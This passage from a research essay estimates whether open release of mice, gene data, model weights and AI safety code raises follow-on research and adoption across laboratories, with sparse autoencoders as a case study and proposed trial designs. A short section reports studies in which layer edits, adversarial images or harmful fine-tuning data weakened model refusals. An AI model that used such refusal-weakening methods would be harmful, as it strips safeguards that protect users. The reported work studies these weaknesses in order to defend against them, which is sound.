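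Scientists who switched from knock-out mice to the newly opened ones would hardly bias the estimate, because the comparison group is so large. The affected articles averaged roughly 13 citations a year, so a 30% gain comes to about 500 citations a year across all 130. Even if all of those had come from the comparison articles, each would have lost only about a quarter of a citation a year, or just over 1%. In that case, though, opening the mice would only have moved research from one mouse to another, a possibility the estimate can't rule out.

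### New people and new topics

Murray and colleagues also asked who was doing the additional work. They sorted citations by whether the senior author, the institution, the journal or the subject keywords had previously been linked to the same mouse.

| Counted by | Change among those already linked to the mouse | Change among those new to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +13% | +38% |
| Institution | +13% | +27% |
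| Journal | +20% | +38% |
| Keyword | −7.5% | +26% |

The changes for existing authors and existing keywords were not statistically significant. Most of the growth therefore came from authors who were new to that mouse, and much of it was on topics nobody had used the mouse to study. These authors may already have published many papers on other mice.

New keywords rose by 26% and citations by 30%, so the average citing paper wasn't more original than before. The range of topics widened because there were more papers and they didn't concentrate on the old subjects.

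The two agreements also had different effects. Scientists could already get Oncomice from the non-profit supplier before the 1999 agreement, so it mostly removed a legal threat to people who wanted to develop applications. Citations then rose by 57% in applied journals and didn't change significantly in basic ones. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. After their agreement, citations more than doubled in basic journals and didn't change in applied ones, though this result comes from only 28 articles. A company can restrict model weights in the same two ways, by withholding them altogether or by releasing them under a licence that forbids some uses.

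*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no fall in the creation of new mice. Opening access to the mice might have discouraged scientists from engineering new ones, because patents exist partly to reward invention.

The results provide little evidence about companies. DuPont could still profit from commercial applications, according to *OncoMouse® Agreement*, the NIH notice announcing the second deal. About 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution. The patent studies described earlier found that free access to articles helped inventors more than academics, but the mouse agreements couldn't have shown such a pattern because they opened the mice only to non-commercial research.

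### Stored materials and gene sequences

Murray and colleagues built on a design by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, who studied biological resource centres. These centres store cells, microbes and other living materials and supply them to laboratories. Scientists are more likely to deposit important materials, so the papers describing deposited materials would be well cited anyway. To avoid this bias, Furman and Stern studied collections that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They found that citations to the associated papers rose after the move.

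A resource centre also checks that each sample matches its label, so part of the gain probably comes from trust in the material as well as easier access. AI code often stops working within a few years, so a similar service would have to keep repositories running as well as store them. An estimate based on resource centres would probably overstate what a laboratory achieves by posting code without maintaining it.

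The third case concerns data. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera were both sequencing human genes. The public project made its sequences free to everyone. Celera used contracts instead of gene patents to limit redistribution and require a licence for commercial use, according to Written Description's *Heidi Williams* (2011). *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*, a summary from the American economics research organisation NBER, notes that the two groups used different methods, so each sequenced some genes first. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted up to two years and ended once the public project had sequenced it too.

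Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by 20% to 30%. If restricted genes got 70% to 80% of the research they would have had without the restrictions, then openness raised research by 25% (1/0.8) to 43% (1/0.7). The 30% gain in the mouse study is within that range.

This comparison would be misleading if the public project had sequenced the more promising genes first, since those would have attracted more research whether or not they were restricted. That is less likely than if Celera had chosen which genes to restrict, because the two projects used different sequencing methods, but it is still possible. Williams found similar results with a range of statistical models.

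The most useful finding for AI safety is Williams's conclusion that Celera's short-term restrictions had lasting negative effects, compared with a world in which the genes had always been public. One possible reason is that scientists who started on freely available genes built up tests and knowledge that made it easier to continue with them. Similarly, if a safety technique is published six months late and laboratories settle on another method in the meantime, the technique could lose more than six months of use.

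The biological studies found that opening an input leads to more follow-on research. The mouse study also found more new researchers and new topics, and the Celera study found more products. Habibi's LLaMA results can't be compared with theirs on newcomers, because Habibi included only language-model researchers who had contributed on GitHub before the release. Anyone who took up programming because of LLaMA is missing from the results, which would make the estimate too low.

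### Research that needs the weights

Surveys of published papers show in more detail what people do with an open model. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the most cited papers that named one of eight families of open language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, in the title or abstract. Of 516 different papers, 242 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, the study also includes 135 papers that used closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3.

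They sorted the uses into eight types. Five are impossible without the weights:

- continuing a model's general training on a large body of new text
- compressing it to run on cheaper hardware
- combining it with another model
- testing how it runs on particular chips
- modifying its structure or inner workings in other ways

Some companies' interfaces allow limited fine-tuning and limited examination of a closed model's internals. Only prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, works as well with closed models as with open ones. About 67% of the open-model papers involved fine-tuning, 27% examined internals and 27% compressed a model. Many did more than one of these.

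In June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service for its closed models accepted at most 512 megabytes of data unless a customer asked for more, half its limit from earlier in the study. Users could choose among three training methods and adjust a few settings. They could see summary measures of how training was going but couldn't inspect the model to see what had changed. OpenAI can change the terms at any time, so a research group can't be sure of finishing a long project under the terms it started with.

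Several of the papers that needed weights were about safety. One team in Singapore identified layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models that matter for refusing harmful requests, then edited those layers to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks. Another team changed individual layers and found that even small edits could lead a model to give harmful answers about subjects such as biotechnology. A third used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output, with a success rate above 80%.

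Researchers can do some safety research on closed models. Using prompts alone, they can test how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how biased it is, or whether it is overconfident. One team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to show that a handful of harmful examples could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and that even harmless training data could do so by accident. The experiment didn't require access to the model's internals, but explaining why the refusals weakened would have. Closed models were also more capable at the time, so researchers who wanted to study the best systems often had no open alternative.

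### Why a list of uses is not an effect

Miller and colleagues show what research open weights make possible. They don't estimate how much research a release adds, and they couldn't from their sample, because they selected the 242 papers for needing weights. None of those studies could therefore have been done on a closed model, but many could have used a different open one.

The researchers found 58 papers that needed Llama-2's weights. Meta released the model in July 2023, a month or so after the first Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates and about three months before Mistral's first model. Suppose that without Llama-2, 45 of the 58 teams would have run much the same experiment on Falcon or Mistral. The release would then have added only 13 papers, though it might have made the other 45 better or quicker to write.

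Some teams that use open weights might otherwise have trained a small model themselves or chosen a different subject. A group that spends a year on compression because Llama-2 is available may have given up other work to do so. The number of papers that use open weights would rise whether or not they displaced other research.

The sample also misses some benefits because it excludes papers that used an open model without naming it in the title or abstract, papers with fewer than two citations, and companies' unpublished work. University researchers contributed to 87% of the open-model papers and company researchers to 50%, with some overlap, but Miller and colleagues point out that academics are more likely to publish. The amount of research that open weights have added could therefore be more or less than the 242 papers counted.

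The difference between the research an open model permits and the research it causes depends on how many other models are open. When there are many, as in Trišović and colleagues' data on the models that scientists adopt, closing one might prevent very little research. If every company closed its weights, researchers would lose the alternatives too. They could still prompt the models, but most work on model internals would happen inside the companies that own them, or on much smaller models that outsiders could afford to train.

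## How could an effect across AI laboratories be estimated?

Most of the studies described so far count papers and citations, but a safety technique does the most good when a company applies it to a model that millions of people use. It is harder to measure whether open release leads companies to do that, because very few companies train the most capable models and they disclose little about how. They can also learn a technique from a new employee or a competitor without anyone publishing it.

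### Techniques that travel in private

In June 2026, the director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Adding other developers of large models, such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, might bring the total to about ten. If one of ten laboratories changes its practice, for any reason, measured adoption changes by ten percentage points.

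All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed the information-sharing agreement mentioned earlier. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* doesn't list safety techniques among its categories, but its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have also shared "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum doesn't describe these protocols or say how many companies use them, so all six members could be using the same technique without any public record of it. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership.

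The other private routes, staff moves and informal conversations, leave even less of a record. In a separate brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that developers may also tell governments informally about new threats and early test results.

Private sharing affects the meaning of an estimate. If the six member companies would have received a technique through the Forum anyway, publishing it would have almost no effect on whether they adopt it, however useful it is. Publication could add users only outside those companies.

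### What laboratories disclose

An outsider who wants to know which techniques a laboratory uses has to rely mostly on four kinds of document.

| Document | What the company describes in it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests and safeguards for a new model | Comes out only with a new model |
| Safety framework | Its rules for handling dangerous capabilities | Covers plans more than practice |
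| Technical report | How it built a model | Often omits details of training |
| Company paper or blog post | Results of its research | Research may never reach a product |

For each technique, the analyst reads every document from each laboratory and assigns one of three codes:

- **Uses:** the laboratory reports applying the technique to a model.
- **Mentions:** the laboratory cites or discusses the technique, or plans to try it.
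- **Silent:** the document contains nothing about the technique.

Recording research and deployment separately helps, because a company can study a technique for years without applying it to a product. A "silent" laboratory may still be using the technique. If a laboratory published no documents in a quarter, the analyst should treat that quarter as missing data rather than as silence.

Adoption dates are also uncertain. If a company reports using a technique in its November system card but not in its March card, it may have started between the two, or before March without disclosing it. The analyst should record the whole interval from March to November and check whether the results depend on the date chosen within it.

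Two people should code each document independently, without knowing how openly the technique came out. Simple agreement between them can be misleading because most entries will be "silent". If both coders choose "silent" 85% of the time, "mentions" 10% and "uses" 5%, they will agree on 73.5% of entries by chance (0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

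Agreement on 90% of entries would give a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.735) / 0.265, or 0.62. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.79, on the similar task of scoring eight alignment papers against a set of research standards.

### A test case: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a useful test case because several laboratories published work on them with different degrees of openness. They address the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. In an Anthropic experiment, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

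A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of "features", ideally with one concept per feature. There are usually many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at once. In its basic form, training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

The first term rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the original activity accurately. The second penalises it for using many features, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The method is simple enough to reimplement from a paper, but training autoencoders for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute. Releasing the paper and releasing the trained weights could therefore have very different effects.

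Two groups published the method in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came from outside the large companies and used small open models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) came from Anthropic and studied a one-layer language model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features.

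OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) came out 16 days later and described 16 million features. That August, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind later released autoencoders for Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

| Work | Date | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Paper and code |
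| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | Paper, a browser for the features, and advice on training |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Paper and examples of features, without the model's size or the units on some plots |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | Paper, code and autoencoder weights for the small GPT-2 model, but only a viewer for GPT-4's features |
| Lieberum and colleagues | August 2024 | Paper, tutorial and weights for more than 2,000 autoencoders |
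| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Paper, tutorial and weights for every size of Gemma 3 |

### Who used them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count as users in research, because each trained autoencoders on its own models. These documents contain less evidence about deployment. In June 2024, OpenAI hoped that the features would help it monitor and steer its models and planned to test this on its most advanced ones, which counts as a mention of deployment rather than as use.

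The clearest sign that one laboratory adopted another's published method came later, when Google DeepMind included cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 and linked to an Anthropic paper for the method. Cross-layer transcoders are a related tool for tracing computations that run through several layers of a model. This shows that Google DeepMind used work Anthropic had made public, but not what it would have done if Anthropic had kept the method private.

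Google DeepMind also lists safety research that the first Gemma Scope made possible, including studies of hallucination, secret knowledge in models, and safer training. The studies of secret knowledge and safer training share authors with Gemma Scope, so an analyst shouldn't count them as independent adoption. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 in its background section, but that passage alone is only a mention. A coder would have to read the paper's experiments before recording a use.

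Counts of repository stars and forks add little to an estimate of adoption across laboratories. OpenAI's code repository *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) had 445 stars and 46 forks by March 2025. These counts suggest moderate interest but don't show whether another laboratory was using the code.

### What else could explain the spread?

Some of the early work on sparse autoencoders was simultaneous discovery. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had independently investigated sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier Anthropic paper, and that this work led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Neither group's 2023 paper therefore explains why the other group started. *Toy Models of Superposition* may have prompted both groups, and a study of the 2023 papers would miss that effect of open release.

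OpenAI almost certainly didn't begin its project in response to Anthropic's May 2024 paper, since 16 days is too short to develop and test a new training method at that scale. The company could still have learned from the 2023 papers.

Researchers also moved between the groups. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the September 2023 paper, and Callum McDougall, who later led Google's technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, both co-wrote Anthropic's May 2024 paper. Two of the nine people credited on OpenAI's paper had left the company within the previous month (Willison, 2024). Departures like these can spread an idea before its paper comes out, though there is no sign that these two passed on unpublished work.

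Adoption can also cause release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper that they released the tools in response to "a surge of recent work" using sparse autoencoders. If an analyst compared Gemma 3 with models that had no such tools, some of the difference in adoption would come from the interest that prompted the release.

A laboratory may also become more willing to release a technique after losing interest in it. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the same team has given lower priority to basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders. If other laboratories lose interest for the same reasons, fewer will adopt the technique after its release, and the comparison will understate the benefit of release.

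An analyst can get even the release date wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on Anthropic's website in May 2024 but reached arXiv only in May 2026. An analyst who used the arXiv date would count two years of adoption as happening before publication.

Several groups were already working on sparse autoencoders, so the large companies would probably have adopted them even if any one of these papers had stayed private. The weights probably mattered more to people outside the companies. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of data (roughly 22 million gigabytes). They argue that such requirements had limited research outside industry, and that autoencoders trained on proprietary models are harder for others to build on. A university group could still train a few autoencoders for a small model, as Cunningham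 and colleagues did. So the weights probably affected which models outsiders could study more than whether they used the method.

Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, nine months before the interpretability tools for it. An event study could test for an effect by comparing the number of interpretability papers on Gemma 3 with the number on similar open models, before and after the tools came out in December 2025.

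### A model of time to adoption

A study of many techniques would need a model of when each laboratory starts using each one. The data would have one row for each combination of technique, laboratory and quarter. The example below is for one technique at one laboratory.

| Quarter | Is the code public? | Does the laboratory start using the technique? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | No |
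| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

The rows end at quarter 4 because a laboratory can start using a technique only once. If a laboratory hasn't started by the end of the study, its rows stop there, which leaves open whether it will start later.

Let h be the probability that a laboratory starts using the technique in a given quarter, if it hasn't done so already. A suitable model is:

log(h / (1 − h)) = laboratory + quarter + age + b × open + c × features + technique

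- The laboratory term allows some laboratories to adopt techniques, or disclose them, more readily than others.
- The quarter term captures changes that affect everyone, such as a new law or a surge of interest in safety.
- The age term allows adoption to speed up or slow down as a technique gets older.
- "Open" is 1 from the quarter of release onwards and 0 before it, so b measures the association between release and adoption.
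- The features are things known before release, such as the topic, the cost of using the technique and the developer's prominence.
- The technique term is a random effect for quality and other differences that the features miss. It assumes that these differences are unrelated to release, so it can't remove selection bias.

The exponential of b is an odds ratio. Suppose a laboratory has a 5% chance per quarter of adopting an unreleased technique, and release doubles the odds. The quarterly chance then rises to about 9.5%, and the chance of adoption within two years rises from about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) to about 55%.

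"Open" must change when the code becomes available. If the analyst marked the technique in the table as open in all four quarters, the two quarters when nobody could download the code would count as evidence that open code doesn't lead to adoption, and release would look less effective than it is.

The model also needs a list of techniques that includes unreleased ones, and outsiders can't compile that list. It therefore works best for studying code or weights released after the paper. To study the release of the paper itself, the analyst would need confidential lists of finished work from laboratories.

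### Forty techniques, not 400

Suppose the study covers 40 techniques, each of which ten laboratories could adopt. The data would then have 400 pairs of technique and laboratory, and several thousand rows. But each technique's developer decides once whether to release it to everyone, so the study has only 40 release decisions to compare. If the open techniques happen to be better, adding laboratories repeats the same unfair comparison.

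A common formula shows how much information such data contain about average adoption:

effective sample = number of pairs / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of laboratories per technique, and r is the correlation between their decisions about the same technique. If r is 1, all the laboratories make the same choice and the effective sample is 400 / 10, or 40. If r is 0.5, it is 400 / 5.5, or about 73. In the second case, an analyst who treated all 400 pairs as independent would report a margin of error less than half the correct size.

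Standard errors should therefore allow for correlation within each technique. The analyst can also shuffle the release histories among the 40 techniques thousands of times and see how often the shuffled data give an estimate as large as the real one. This test accounts for the small number of techniques, but it can't correct for selection bias.

### Spillovers and unrecorded use

Releasing one technique can change the adoption of another. Suppose two laboratories would adopt technique A and two others would adopt technique B if both stayed private. After A's release, five laboratories use A, including one that would otherwise have used B. A now has four more users than B (5 − 1), but its release added only three users to A. The release raised the number of laboratories using either technique by two, from four to six.

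Spillovers can also hide an effect. Code for A might include tools that make B easier to use. If B gained one user instead of losing one, the gap would be 5 − 3 = 2, less than the true effect on A.

Unrecorded use creates a different error, because release can make existing users more visible. Suppose three laboratories learn a withheld technique privately and start using it, but report this only after its paper comes out. The model would record three new adoptions, and an event study would show a jump at release, even though no laboratory had changed what it did. The opposite can happen with very common techniques, because companies may stop reporting methods that everyone uses.

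### Has anyone measured this effect?

No published study appears to estimate how much open release changes AI laboratories' adoption of safety techniques. *Position*, a 2025 paper separate from the one on code sharing discussed earlier, argues that laboratories should have to release small versions of their most advanced models. It uses a term from causal inference, "natural experiment", to describe Meta's LLaMA release and counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from LLaMA, but it does not estimate the effect on adoption by laboratories.

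Like the earlier count of papers that needed open weights, this one has no comparison group. The first LLaMA weights leaked publicly about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers, so an event outside Meta's control did affect access. But the count doesn't separate the effect of the leak from the effect of Meta's own releases. The most relevant claim in *Position* is that several of the resulting tools or methods later transferred to proprietary models. A list of those transfers, with the laboratories and dates, would be a good start for the time-to-adoption data.

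### Randomising the release date

A funder could avoid most of these problems by randomising when code is released. It would recruit teams that have published a safety paper and finished its code, then use a lottery to decide which teams post their code immediately and which wait a year. No team would have to keep its code private permanently, which should make teams more willing to take part. Holding a separate lottery for each topic and type of institution would keep the two groups similar in those respects.

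The main comparison should end when the second group posts its code. After that, the study would measure only the effect of a head start, as in the Davis trials of free access. Because citations are slow to appear, the funder should also search for the technique's name and survey likely users.

Some teams will post early or email their code to anyone who asks. The analyst should still compare the whole groups, including the teams that broke the rules, as with a university mandate. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second have public code during the year, the lottery has changed release by only 70 percentage points, so the measured effect will be about 70% of the effect of releasing code.

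Where companies already delay papers, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, the end of an embargo offers an easier comparison. A fixed six-month rule prevents authors from choosing a release date when interest is high. The analyst would need to get the company's confidential list of embargoed papers and look for laboratories that adopted equivalent methods before the embargo ended. A change in the rule would be even more useful. If a company cut its embargo from six months to three, an analyst could compare papers finished just before and just after the change.

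Researchers should register the main outcome, follow-up period and coding rules before they see any results. If they tested ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold and release affected none of them, they would still have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Navaie registered a protocol of this kind for a survey of research practice, in which two coders score at least 30 alignment papers on five yes-or-no measures. In a pilot with one coder, none of ten papers cited an independent check of its central claim. Independent checks would be a poor main outcome for a trial because there might be too few to compare.

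The study should also ask laboratories confidentially about each technique, including whether they have tested it, whether they use it on a deployed model, when they started and how they first heard of it. Asking about a few invented techniques as well would reveal careless answers. The Frontier Model Forum already has a secure way to collect such information, but its member companies support it, so a university or government institute would be more independent. Whoever collects the answers could publish only totals.

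Even a partial survey would help with the correction for visibility described earlier. If laboratories confirmed 12 uses and only five appeared in their public documents, those documents would have captured about 42% of actual use.

### How many projects would a trial need?

A standard formula gives the number of projects needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The effect d is on a logarithmic scale, so a 20% increase is log(1.2), or 0.182. The term s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the outcome across projects. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

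If s is 0.7, each group needs 15.68 × 0.49 / 0.0332, or about 231 papers. If s is 1.3, each group needs about 800 papers. A paper one standard deviation above average has about twice the typical number of citations when s is 0.7, and about 3.7 times the typical number when s is 1.3. The larger value seems closer to how uneven citations really are.

The formula is only a guide, because many papers will have no citations in the first year and zero has no logarithm. Simulating the trial with citation data from earlier papers would give a better figure.

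A trial with 800 papers per group would be hard to fill. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, some of which would have no code, and the trial would need 1,600. If early citations and the authors' records from before the lottery explained half the variation in the outcome, the requirement would fall to about 400 papers per group. The required numbers would roughly double if rule-breaking meant that the lottery changed the share of papers released by only 70 percentage points, because sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

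By the same formula, a study of 40 techniques, 20 released and 20 unreleased, could reliably detect only large effects. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, release would have to raise the outcome by about 86% if the standard deviation is 0.7, and more than triple it if the standard deviation is 1.3.

Spillovers could require an even larger trial. To limit them, the funder could give groups of closely connected teams the same release date, using co-authorship records to help identify the groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Techniques may therefore spread slowly between the two communities, but a trial would need smaller groups within safety. With ten projects per group and a correlation of 0.1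 between their outcomes, the trial would need 1.9 times as many projects, or about 440 instead of 231 in each half.

### The cost of waiting

If 231 teams wait a year to release their code, and each release would have led one more research group to use the technique for half that year, the delays would prevent about 115 years of use in total. The funder could reduce this loss by delaying only a quarter of the projects. The trial would then need 616 projects instead of 462, but only 154 would have to wait.

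Randomising a delay that already exists would be better still. Suppose a funder pays engineers to clean up research code and receives three times as many applications as the engineers can handle in a year. Choosing the order by lottery would create a comparison group without making the average project wait any longer.

Delaying release can also give the developer a head start. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a theoretical model of competition between laboratories, finds that sharing research immediately can remove part of their incentive to race, while the head start from a delay restores some of it. The model treats publishing safety findings separately from publishing capability findings. A delay probably matters less for a tool that only monitors models than for a training method that also makes them more useful.

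The lottery should exclude fixes for serious weaknesses in deployed models, which shouldn't wait a year, and code that would mainly help attackers, which shouldn't be released because of a random draw. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, repeats Shevlane and Dafoe's point that the balance between attackers and defenders differs from field to field. It adds that no public benchmark yet measures this balance for such systems working on their own. Reviewers would therefore have to judge each project individually. A trial could adapt Navaie's proposal for four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about dangerous information.

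The reviewers should decide which projects to exclude before the lottery. If they knew its outcome, they might remove risky projects only from the group due for immediate release, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The exclusions also limit how widely the trial's findings apply. A trial that left out most research on attacks and defences might provide plenty of evidence about interpretability tools but very little about protection against jailbreaks.

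Private sharing could provide evidence about the excluded techniques. The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop tools that it considers too sensitive to publish. A private tool can go to one company before another, so a lottery could decide separately when each company receives it. With 40 tools, each developed by one of the six members and offered to the other five, there would be 200 random assignments instead of 40. The companies would have to accept that a competitor might sometimes get a safety tool a few months before they do. The result would apply to private sharing rather than open release.
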